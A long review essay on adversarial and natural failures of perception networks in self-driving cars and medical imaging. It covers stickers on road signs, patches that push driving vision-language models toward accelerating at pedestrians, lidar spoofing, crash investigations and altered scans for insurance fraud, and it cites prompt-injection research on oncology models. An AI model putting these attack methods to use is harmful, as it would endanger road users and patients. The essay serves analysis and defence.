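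In the original papers, the three attacks transferred to unfamiliar models 51.6% of the time on average, compared with 6.7% in these tests. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because earlier work generally averaged over individual video frames, while Wang and colleagues scored a whole approach to the sign. The attacks also ranked differently in these tests. Jia and colleagues' attack, which had the highest published rate (89.8%), failed on every car, while the extended stop-sign stickers, which had the lowest (18.9%), produced one of the two successes.

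Each combination of car and sticker had only three runs. At the usual 95% confidence level, three failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as 63%, and three successes with one as low as 37%. No successes for one car and one sticker is therefore weak evidence that the attack rarely works on that car, but 84 failures in 90 runs leave little doubt that these attacks rarely worked under the test conditions. Wang and colleagues also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. That estimate is generous because it includes every car sold by five brands, one of which they didn't test.

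### How a car remembers a sign

Wang and colleagues suspected that what the cars do after detecting a sign was part of the explanation. They parked each car, displayed a sign in front of it for one or three seconds, removed the sign, waited up to a minute, and then drove past where it had been. In every run, three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Ordinary tracking software typically drops an object within about three seconds of last detecting it, but these cars store the sign's type and position until they have passed it.

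This makes hiding a sign much harder than single frames suggest. Divide the approach into m moments, each just long enough for the car to detect and store a sign, and let f₁, f₂ and so on be the attack's chance of success at each one. If the moments are independent,

chance of hiding a real sign throughout = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_m

chance of making a false sign appear = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − f_m)

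If an attacker has an independent 90% chance of hiding a sign at each of ten moments, the sign stays hidden throughout only 35% of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). A false sign needs to work only once, so at the same 90% chance it is nearly certain to succeed. Even a false sign that works 10% of the time at each moment would succeed in 65% of approaches.

Treating the ten outcomes as independent is a simplification. The light, the print and the car's software stay much the same during an approach, so a sticker that works at one moment will probably work at the next. If the ten outcomes always agreed, both kinds of attack would succeed 90% of the time. Real stickers probably fall between full independence and full agreement.

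Wang and colleagues applied formulas of this kind to research detectors, using success rates measured at different distances. When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, the extended stop-sign stickers hid the sign in an average of 56.8% of frames, but their estimated success rate over a whole approach was 6.6%. The stickers worked in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, and a single stretch where they often fail is enough for the car to store the sign. The success rate of Zhao and colleagues' attack fell from 87.1% to 45.1% when it hid a sign, while their version that creates a false sign reached 87.6%.

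The same arithmetic affects which improvements are worth making. One published refinement raised the share of frames in which a false sign appeared by about 22 percentage points, but it raised the estimated success rate over a whole approach by only about two points, because that rate was already 98%.

Memory can't explain all 28 failures, though, because Car 1 has no memory for signs and still resisted all six stickers. Car 2 does have one and was the only car fooled.

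The test conditions probably also made the attacks look weaker than they would be on a road. A car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph but only about 3 at 35 mph, so the slow approach gave each car far more chances to detect the sign. The scoring also counts an attack as failed if the car detects the stop sign just before passing it. A car travelling at 30 mph needs about 13 metres to stop even when braking hard, so if it relies on the sign and first detects it at 10 metres, it cannot stop in time.

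Wang and colleagues tested only hidden signs on the four cars. They did not try false signs, which the formulas suggest are easier, or stickers that turn one sign into another, as in the 2017 experiment. If the car keeps its first stored reading, a sticker of this last kind has to work when the car first detects the sign from far away. If a later reading replaces the stored one, a speed limit sticker has to work at close range.

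The tests also recorded only the symbol on the dashboard, not how missing a sign would affect driving. The car had a human driver, who could still see the stop sign and brake. A missing symbol is more serious in cars that react to signs automatically. A robotaxi may have the sign on a stored map, but no map contained the temporary signs in the car park, so the experiment couldn't show how much that safeguard helps.

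### Patches against models that answer in words

Some newer research designs use a vision-language model, which takes camera images and answers in text, for example by recommending that the car brake for a pedestrian. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues attacked three of these models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, in a driving simulator (*Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, 2026).

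In one scene, the car approaches a crossing at 30 km/h while a pedestrian walks across, and the patch fills an advertising panel on a bus shelter. In the other, the car drives past a billboard at 85 km/h, with a concrete barrier on the car's right. With only black-box access, the attackers queried the model about 6,000 times for each patch, adjusting the patch to bring the answer closer to "accelerate" in the first scene or "turn right" in the second.

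With the patch, the models recommended the unsafe action in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without it. Dolphins mentioned the pedestrian in 92% of frames without the patch and in 21% with it. LeapVAD still mentioned the pedestrian in 48% of frames with the patch, but it recommended the unsafe action in 68%, so it did both in at least 16% of frames.

The percentages count bad recommendations in frames taken half a second apart, rather than manoeuvres, and Fernandez and colleagues don't report how often the simulated car hit the pedestrian or the barrier. A car could ignore an isolated error by waiting for several frames to agree, but that would not have helped much here, since the errors lasted 6.2 to 7.8 frames in a row on average. The paper gives eight to twelve frames for each run, which is puzzling because at 85 km/h the car covers the 80 metres from which the billboard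 is visible in 3.4 seconds, enough for only about seven frames.

The result is also limited because it comes from a simulator, which leaves out some of what weakens a printed pattern on a real road. In addition, the three models use only a camera, so they have no lidar or radar data to check the images against. Fernandez and colleagues say the next step is to test physical displays on a closed course.

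*Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2025), a companion study of transfer, found that patches designed for one of the three models kept 73% to 91% of their effect on the others. Attacks on commercial cars were much less successful, with two successes in 30. Shared parts are probably one reason for the difference, since patches transferred especially well between Dolphins and LeapVAD, which process images with related components. A manufacturer's private network may have less in common with any public model.

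Other recent attacks alter the video instead of the road. The attack in *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali, 2026) changed the answers of two general-purpose video models in 71% to 97% of cases, and of the driving model Dolphins in 46% to 47%. The paper measures the change by word overlap, so a harmless rewording can count as a success. It also calls the evidence in this field fragmented, because no study combines moving video, realistic attacker access and control of the car from start to finish.

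Zeng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, write that transfer attacks weaken when the model they were developed on differs from the target. Their own digital attack partly avoids this weakness by assuming access to gradients from part of the target network, which most outsiders lack. Anyone who can change a car's video feed from the inside has already broken into its systems and could probably interfere with the car more directly.

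### Attacks on lidar

Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, so a pattern on a billboard doesn't affect it. In lidar spoofing, the attacker sends extra pulses that make the sensor record a nonexistent surface or miss a real one. This is harder than leaving a sticker by the road, because the attacker has to hit a small sensor on a moving car with well-timed light.

An attacker can also mislead the sensor more crudely, with tape. *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) describes an attack that researchers from Munich presented in August 2026, which involves placing a specific kind of tape over a lidar or a camera. Laskov gives no success rates. The attacker has to touch each car, so the method can't affect every passing vehicle as a roadside patch might, but it shows that simple materials can still be used to attack a car with a lidar.

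### Why anyone would bother

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, ask what an attacker would gain from a small change to an input. They argue that if there is an easier way to reach the same goal without causing a labelling error, research on labelling errors may be missing something important about the system's security. For example, an attacker could put a bag over a stop sign or knock it down, and self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway.

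Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that people alter inputs to beat machines. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing crop the picture or film a television screen to get past automatic copyright checks. But these changes are large and obvious, because the viewers don't mind them. Two years later, in 2020, *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* made the related criticism that it is unclear how the usual threat model applies to vision systems in real use.

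The way people interfere with robotaxis fits this argument. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that a man in Denver stopped dozens of Waymo cars by pulling in front of them and setting out traffic cones, and also threw eggs at the cars. The cones worked because the cars' networks recognised them correctly and the cars treated the area as closed. Waymo put the total cost at roughly $2,000, and the district attorney's office declined to press charges.

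Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues gave the wider dispute its slogan with the title of their 2023 paper, *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they brought together academics and people from industry and could not identify a real attacker who had computed gradients to craft an attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still relies on that finding for network intrusion, and argues that the most practical attacks there are blind changes, which need no knowledge of the model.

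Attackers may be able to find the same weaknesses without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best one. The bus shelter and billboard attacks also used only queries to the model. But they queried research models that anyone can download, and an attacker can't send 6,000 queries to a stranger's car in traffic.

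Stealth is a better reason to prefer a sticker. Drivers notice a bag over a stop sign, and someone will soon remove it. A sticker that passes for graffiti might stay up for months and affect only automated cars. Fernandez and colleagues warn in their transfer study that a single patch could mislead vehicles from several manufacturers. A stealthy sticker could appeal to someone who wants to cause crashes without being caught, or to discredit one company. The plan is less attractive because 28 of 30 combinations had no effect in the commercial tests. To know whether a sticker works, the attacker would have to get hold of the target car and test the sticker on it, as Wang and colleagues did.

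None of these works documents a malicious use of an adversarial sticker or patch on a public road. Tangermann's account of attacks on robotaxis mentions cones, eggs, slashed tyres, graffiti and arson. Someone may still have tried a sticker without being detected. If a car ran a stop sign with a few odd marks on it, investigators could easily attribute the error to an ordinary detection failure.

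## Driving failures in glare, fog and rare scenes

A self-driving car can fail to detect objects when low sun shines into its camera, fog hides the car ahead, or a truck sheds a load unlike anything in the training data. Natural robustness is robustness to perturbations like these, which nobody designed to fool the network. Because no attacker is searching for the worst case, the risk depends on how often each condition occurs and how much worse the network performs in it.

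Suppose a car drives 1% of its miles in fog, and its detector makes errors 50 times as often there as in clear air. It will make 50 errors in fog for every 99 in clear air, so 1% of the driving produces about a third of the errors. Errors in bad weather also tend to come in long runs, and a tracker that can fill in one missed frame can't fill in several seconds of frames missed because of glare.

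### Testing on damaged and unusual images

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced the standard laboratory test in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They damaged the ImageNet test photos in 15 ways, including noise, blur, snow, fog and heavy compression, each at five strengths. For each kind of damage, they added up a network's error rates at the five strengths and divided the total by AlexNet's. The average of the 15 ratios is the mean corruption error. AlexNet scores 100%, and lower scores are better.

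A new network can misclassify fewer damaged images than an old one even if damage raises its error rate just as much. Suppose an old network misclassifies 40% of clean photos and 70% of foggy ones, and a new network misclassifies 25% and 55%. The new one is better in fog, but fog raises both error rates by 30 percentage points. Hendrycks and Dietterich found roughly this pattern. The extra error caused by damage hardly changed in relative terms from AlexNet to the much more accurate ResNet designs.

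The benchmark is a rough guide to how well a network would handle driving. It gives image compression the same weight as snow, overlays fog digitally, and scores labels for single photos rather than a car's behaviour over several seconds. It also leaves out rare scenes with clear visibility.

*SEFAR*, by Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026), is a method for finding such scenes. It starts with a rule, such as that the car must not accelerate if another vehicle is within ten metres ahead in the same lane, and with road photos on which the network follows that rule. An image generator then changes a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the other vehicle's colour, and the method checks whether the network still follows the rule. If it doesn't, a second model identifies what the failures have in common, and the search continues from those shared features. Changing the vehicle ahead to a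 truck consistently produced failures, and so did changing its colour to blue, green or teal, the last of which wasn't on the testers' original list.

Like an attack, this method searches for failures, but it searches only plausible scenes and doesn't measure how often they occur. An image generator may also change more than the car's colour, so a developer would want to check whether the failures recur with real teal cars.

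### Tesla's cameras in poor visibility

The most extensive public record of how a deployed driving system performs in bad visibility concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, brakes and accelerates under a human driver's supervision. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, began investigating in October 2024 after four reported crashes. In March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002), which Electrek (2026) describes as the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026), the document that opened the analysis, covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one fatal and one causing an injury. NHTSA was also examining six more recent incidents.

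The alleged defect is in the software meant to detect when the cameras' view has deteriorated and warn the driver. Tesla added this software when it began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in 2021. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions such as glare or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses also revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

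The late warning is a design failure, separate from the perception failure of missing the vehicle ahead. It matters because FSD depends on a human to catch perception errors. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, NHTSA writes that the drivers may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle, or that they were responsible for stepping in. NHTSA asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also asks Tesla to assess 15 public statements, including "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions".

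In another of the letter's 24 requests, NHTSA asks whether updates meant to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility also led to more missed hazards. The ten-scan table shows the same trade-off.

According to NHTSA, Tesla said on an April 2025 earnings call that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. Tesla had begun a separate update to the warning software in June 2024, the day after it submitted its report on the fatal crash of November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, that update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time.

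Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA extended the deadline for eight of the requests to 23 September (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The investigation was apparently still open on 5 December, when *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an AI-written Chinese article, discussed it as a current case.

Whether nine crashes is a small number depends on how far the cars drove in glare or fog. 力基咨询's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), a Chinese overview of the Tesla investigations, gives Tesla's figure of more than 10 billion miles driven with FSD by May 2026. Most of those miles were presumably in clear weather, so the total can't be used to work out the risk in glare or fog. NHTSA also believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. In its letter, the agency requests monthly mileage by model and driving mode but not by visibility, so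 even a complete answer wouldn't give the crash rate in fog.

### Cameras alone, or with radar and lidar

One document Tesla gave NHTSA is titled "Radar Saves Us". The regulator considers it particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras, and has asked for the messages and test records behind it. The title alone doesn't show whether the document argues for keeping radar. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), which relays Electrek's reporting, adds that engineers had warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras, and that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, overruled them. Musk reportedly conceded in a private message that high-resolution radar plus cameras would work better than cameras alone, but maintained no good enough radar was available.

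Musk's public argument, as 试驾备忘录 summarises it, is that sensors which disagree confuse the system and create more risk than a single type of sensor would. There is something to this. Suppose that in fog a camera misses a stopped car 20% of the time and brakes for nothing on 1% of empty stretches, while a radar has rates of 5% and 3%. If their errors are independent, the result depends on the rule that combines them:

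| Rule | Misses the stopped car | Brakes for nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Camera alone | 20% | 1% |
| Brake if either sensor reports an obstacle | 1% | 4% |
| Brake only if both do | 24% | 0.03% |

These numbers are invented, but they show that adding a sensor can make misses more common if the rule is badly chosen. A good system would rely more on the radar in fog and more on the camera in clear air. To do that, it has to detect when the camera's image is poor, an ability NHTSA says Tesla's software lacked.

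According to 力基咨询, critics of the camera-only design say that glare, fog and dust are physical problems that software updates cannot fundamentally solve. Supporters say that cameras resemble how people perceive the road and that performance will improve with more data. The critics seem right about the physical limit, since no software can recover a car that left no trace in the image. But a camera-only car can still slow down enough to stop within the distance its cameras can see, as a careful driver does. 试驾备忘录 reports that Tesla's November 2026 release, FSD V15, adjusted how the car controls its speed in bad weather.

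The nine crashes are therefore stronger evidence against Tesla's warnings and speed choices than against cameras themselves. Radar would probably have given some of those cars a second chance to detect the obstacle, but the public documents don't show how many. Comparing Tesla's record with Waymo's wouldn't isolate the effect of their different sensors, because the fleets also drive in different places and a Tesla running FSD has a human supervisor at the wheel, unlike a Waymo robotaxi.

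### The death in Tempe

Extra sensors did not prevent the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving test car. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. KPBS (2019) reported that the car had radar, lidar and a camera. The road was dry and had street lighting, according to the investigators' summary.

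The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was doing about 44 mph and was some 110 metres away. The report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates transport accidents, reconstructs what followed (NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019)):

| Seconds before impact | What the system took her for | Where it expected her to go |
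| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere (stationary) |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Nowhere or along the next lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

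The changing label was a perception failure, but a design choice made it much worse. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It therefore kept treating a person walking steadily across the road as a new object with no history of movement. The design also "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", according to investigators quoted in WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*.

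A car braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 28 metres to stop from 44 mph, a distance it would cover in 1.4 seconds without braking. If the software had kept the track and predicted her crossing even 2.5 seconds before impact, the car could have stopped. Detecting that something was moving sideways into the car's lane would have been enough, even without classifying it.

The system recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had been worried about false alarms, so it had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response, during which the system could check the hazard or the human operator could take over. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. By a rough calculation, full braking at the start of the delay would have about halved that speed. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving. Streetsblog USA (2018), reporting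 on the preliminary findings, quotes the NTSB's account that the company did not enable emergency braking under computer control.

The operator was the only remaining safeguard and, according to the Tempe police, was watching a television show on a phone. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. This order of blame is debatable, because Uber had designed a car that relied on a person to brake in an emergency, and people are bad at monitoring a machine when they rarely have to intervene.

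### Red lights and school buses

In some failures, the car appears to detect the scene well enough but responds wrongly. A separate NHTSA investigation of FSD, opened in October 2025, began with 58 reports of traffic violations such as running red lights, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. 力基咨询 notes that some of the cars stopped completely at the red light and then drove into the junction anyway. Investigators inferred that the fault might lie in decision-making rather than signal recognition. Such a failure is also hard for a driver to catch, because few people expect a car that has stopped for a red light to start moving again before the light changes.

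Robotaxis have no driver to correct the software's mistakes. In September 2025 a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta, and NHTSA opened an investigation in response the following month (NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*). In December Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update (School Bus Fleet). By January 2026 the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted about two dozen cases there (Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps*, 2026). On 12 January another Waymo passed an Austin bus that was loading children, and it happened again on 25 March (Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*).

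A car might pass a bus because it fails to recognise the flashing lights and stop arm, or because it recognises them but misjudges when it may go. The number of violations doesn't show which happened, but their dates show that the recall didn't end the problem. Unlike one driver's bad habit, a software mistake can recur in every car running the same version.

Waymo says that none of the Austin incidents involved a collision and that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. The first claim is a matter of record, and the second is plausible but harder to check. School Bus Fleet notes that human drivers committed the vast majority of the thousands of violations Austin has reported this school year, but they also vastly outnumber Waymos. A fair comparison would need the number of times each group met a stopped bus.

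On 23 January 2026, a Waymo with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old in a school zone in Santa Monica, California. The Santa Monica Daily Press describes it as a low-speed crash. Like the pedestrian in Tempe, the child was crossing mid-block, but that alone doesn't make the crash a perception failure. A child can step out too late for any driver to stop, and the question is then whether the car was going slowly enough for a street full of children.

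### How the crash rates compare with human driving

Individual failures can't show whether automated cars are more dangerous than human drivers, who also crash in fog and run red lights. The strongest published comparison comes from a team at Waymo. Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million miles of driverless Waymo travel with human benchmarks for the same cities, and found 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. The gap is too large to dismiss as an artefact of the method. But the miles came from Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, which get hardly any snow, and an average may not show whether the cars miss some groups of pedestrians more often than others. The mileage is also far too low to compare deaths reliably.

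Tesla's figures are much weaker evidence. Musk has shown a chart claiming 85% fewer crashes with FSD, and other Tesla executives have called it ten times safer than a human driver. In a letter to NHTSA published by Senator Markey's office (2026), senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, drawing on a Reuters investigation, set out why such claims mislead:

- Tesla counted its own crashes in which an airbag deployed, but compared them with a federal count of crashes after which a vehicle was towed away, which includes many milder ones.
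- It compared fairly new Teslas with the average car on US roads, which is older and lacks some modern safety features.
- It attributed a crash to FSD only if the system was active within five seconds of impact. NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds.
- A crash that destroys the car's communications may never reach Tesla's automatic count.

The first of these could create the appearance of a large advantage where none exists. If human drivers had two tow-away crashes for every airbag crash, a Tesla as safe as the average car would appear to crash half as often. The senators are critics of the company, but readers can check this objection without trusting them.

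A more basic problem with judging FSD's networks by its crash rate is that the rate measures the software and a human supervisor together. If the networks miss a car but the driver notices it in time to prevent a crash, the rate doesn't include the error. The same system could have a very different record without a driver.

Raw crash counts can make driving systems look less safe than they are. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems in July 2026, four of them fatal, the highest monthly total so far. The number of paying FSD users had grown by 56% in a year, according to 力基咨询, so the total could have risen even if each mile had become safer. NHTSA's reporting rule does not require companies to disclose how many miles their cars drive, and Markey and Blumenthal have asked the agency to change that. They also want companies to report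 operating conditions, which would make it possible to compare the cars' crash rates in fog and clear air.

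## Altered scans and hidden instructions in medical diagnosis

A great deal of money depends on what a scan shows, because a diagnosis can determine whether an insurer pays for an operation or a regulator approves a drug. More people therefore stand to gain from a misread scan than from a car misreading a stop sign. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* that health care is "a plausible ground zero" for real adversarial attacks because somebody profits from a wrong diagnosis, that person can often get access to the image before the network processes it, and a change too faint to notice is enough to fool the network.

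### Who profits from a wrong diagnosis

Dishonest billing is common. Finlayson and colleagues describe US medical fraud as a $250 billion industry. An earlier paper, *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018), cites a Florida dermatologist who received 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. To stop such fraud, an insurer might pay for surgery only if a neural network confirms the skin cancer. A dishonest dermatologist could then add faint noise to photos of harmless moles so that the network labels them malignant. An insurer could instead alter images of mild eye disease so that fewer patients qualify for treatment. A drug company could make tumours appear to shrink in a trial.

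Some people already choose which true information to submit based on how an algorithm will treat it. The Endocrine Society advised doctors treating patients with obesity to list the specific diseases that make up "metabolic syndrome" rather than bill for the syndrome itself, because insurers tend to reject claims that combine it with obesity. Finlayson and colleagues place this in a grey area between fraud and good practice, since it also helps patients get coverage.

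The schemes that use altered images need a payer or regulator that accepts a network's reading as proof. In 2018 the group called it "seemingly inevitable" that insurers would start to require such readings, and in 2019 they wrote that many insurers were beginning to ask for images and text to support claims. Asking for an image is a much smaller step than letting a network decide the claim. If a doctor makes the diagnosis and the network only assists, changing the network's score earns nothing unless the doctor's opinion changes too.

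### Who can reach the image, and what else they could do

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, point out that outside clinics send images to hospitals on unprotected discs, and that hospitals will probably send them on to the companies that run the models. An attacker with access to the file avoids most of the difficulties of attacking a road sign, because they don't have to print the pattern and clinics take images from standard positions with standard exposure.

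But somebody who can alter the file can usually do something simpler, such as substituting a scan from a patient who has the disease or typing a false finding into the record. Gilmer and colleagues raised the same objection about stop signs, and it is stronger in medicine because the attacker is often the person who writes the record.

Finlayson and colleagues reply that retinal images, X-rays and skin photos are often as distinctive as fingerprints. An insurer could compare each new image with the patient's earlier ones and check whether anyone has submitted it before. Either check would make repeated swapping difficult, but an adversarially altered image would pass both because it still shows the right patient. Finlayson and colleagues therefore expect fraudsters to swap images first and turn to adversarial noise only after insurers learn to catch the swaps. A fraudster could also restrict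 the noise to borderline cases, where specialists disagree about the diagnosis and an auditor can't easily show that the network was wrong.

This answers the objection only when a payer relies on a network and checks identity carefully but doesn't check whether the file has changed. Otherwise, swapping is easier. It also does little to answer the objection for attackers who want to harm a patient, since they could do that with a false entry in the record, without any machine learning.

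Even a fraudster who needs an image of the right patient can avoid adversarial noise by using an image generator to add signs of disease to the patient's own scan or remove them. *Jekyll* (2021) examines such fakes as a means of medical fraud. These fakes can mislead a doctor as well as a network, whereas faint noise changes only the network's output.

### How small a change is enough

Medical networks are easy to fool in the laboratory. Finlayson and colleagues built three classifiers, modelled on well-known medical systems, to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photos, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and melanoma in skin photos. The classifiers were right 88% to 95% of the time on unaltered images. Projected gradient descent with full access to the network reduced the accuracy of all three to 0%, using changes that people couldn't see.

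In a transfer attack, accuracy fell to 0.01% for the retinal photos, 15.1% for the X-rays and 37.9% for the skin photos. The substitute networks had the same design as the targets, which helps the attacker, but the group argues this is realistic because medical developers reuse a few standard designs. Other transfer attacks have done much less damage. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers* (Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem, 2026) tested a network that finds malaria parasites in blood samples. Its accuracy was 97.9% on ordinary images, 81% under a transfer attack and 0% when the attacker had full access to the network.

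The 2018 group also tried visible patches, which work on any image. Patches prepared on a substitute network reduced accuracy to below 10% in all three tasks. Pasting in a piece of a real image that the network strongly associated with the wrong answer left accuracy between 67.5% and 92.1%, so covering part of the picture doesn't explain the effect. An eye doctor could stick such a patch on the camera lens without altering any computer files.

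In *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Stability of Deep Learning Models* (2021), Joel, Umrao and colleagues at Yale trained one network each for CT, mammography and MRI to decide whether a lesion was cancer. They used 2,600 lung nodules, 1,696 breast lesions and 4,000 brain lesions, and kept a third of each set for testing. They then attacked the networks with full access to the weights. After a perturbation of 0.004, accuracy was 25.6% for CT, 23.9% for mammography and 6.4% for MRI, figures that Borra, Dey and colleagues cite in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026). The table gives the share of correct answers under projected gradient descent, with a CIFAR-10 network for comparison.

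| Largest change to any pixel value | CT | Mammography | MRI | CIFAR-10 photos |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75.4% | 76.4% | 93.6% | 86.1% |
| 0.001 | 41.8% | 45.4% | 61.4% | 85.3% |
| 0.002 | 26.9% | 27.7% | 24.3% | 81.9% |
| 0.004 | 25.6% | 23.9% | 6.4% | 71.9% |

A change of 0.004 is about one brightness step.

The figures in the bottom row mostly reflect how accurate each network was before the attack, so the low figure for MRI does not necessarily mean it is the most fragile. With only two possible answers, reversing every answer would turn an accuracy of 93.6% into 6.4%, 75.4% into 24.6% and 76.4% into 23.6%, and the measured figures are almost identical. The attack apparently pushed each image away from the network's original answer, which corrected its mistakes as well as spoiling its right answers. An attacker who knew the true diagnoses would leave the mistakes alone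 and bring all three figures close to zero, as in the 2018 tests.

In the row for 0.002, the MRI network appears to have been the hardest to fool. If right and wrong answers were equally easy to reverse, the attack reversed about 79% of the MRI network's answers, compared with 95% for CT and 92% for mammography.

Adversarial training raised accuracy under the 0.002 attack substantially, to 67.7% for CT, 63.4% for mammography and 87.2% for MRI. These figures were still below the ordinary networks' accuracy on unaltered scans. Joel and colleagues note that another team found little benefit from adversarial training on skin photos, retinal scans and chest X-rays.

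### Why scans may be more fragile than photographs

At 0.004, the CIFAR-10 network still classified 71.9% of photos correctly, while the medical networks misclassified nearly all the scans they had previously got right. Joel and colleagues suggest two reasons. Medical scans are highly standardised, so even a small change can make one look very unlike the others to the network. The networks may also be larger than their task requires, which can make their error rise steeply around each image. Hasan and colleagues cite a third possibility, that the diseased area and its background look alike in many scans.

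The comparison with CIFAR-10 may exaggerate the difference. Each CIFAR-10 photo contains only 3,072 numbers, and according to the linear argument, an image with more pixels is easier to attack when the limit on changes to each pixel is the same. If the scans were larger than the photos, some of the gap comes from their size rather than their medical content.

Standardisation also helps defenders. *LatAtk* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Ma and colleagues found medical images take smaller perturbations to attack than photographs, but that software can easily detect the altered images because the changes extend well beyond the diseased area. *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* found that detectors for CT, mammography and MRI worked better on larger perturbations. Attackers therefore face a trade-off between a stronger effect and a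 lower risk of detection. Li and colleagues designed their attack to ease this trade-off by confining the changes to the diseased area.

### What a clinician's review catches

Faint adversarial noise does not change what a radiologist sees in a scan, so the attack succeeds mainly if the radiologist defers to the network's score or nobody looks at the scan. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared a system for diabetic eye disease, the first allowed to make a diagnosis from images without a clinician.

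Faked scans are harder for clinicians to catch. HealthITSecurity's *Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models Can Be Tricked By Cyberattacks* reports on a University of Pittsburgh study in which an image generator altered mammograms to look cancerous or healthy. The altered images changed a cancer-detection network's diagnosis in 69.1% of the cases it had originally got right. Five breast radiologists then tried to pick out the fakes and found between 29% and 71% of them. They knew that some of the images were fake, whereas a radiologist in a clinic would have no reason to suspect it.

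Software could screen for fakes, but this is difficult because attacks are rare. *Enhancing tumor deepfake detection in MRI scans using adversarial feature fusion ensembles* (Ali, Basha and colleagues, 2025) reports 91.5% accuracy at telling genuine brain scans from ones with tumours added or removed. Nearly half of the scans in the study were altered. In a hospital where only one scan in 10,000 was altered, a detector that was right 91.5% of the time on both genuine and altered scans would raise about 850 false alarms for each altered scan.

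Measuring how easily an attack changes a model's answer may help identify scans that need a human reader. Joel and colleagues set aside the 20% of test images whose answers were easiest to change. Without them, accuracy rose from 75.4% to 81.3% for CT, from 76.4% to 80.1% for mammography and from 93.6% to 98.8% for MRI. The researchers propose sending such images to a radiologist, which would help with ordinary errors even without an attack.

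### Instructions hidden in an image

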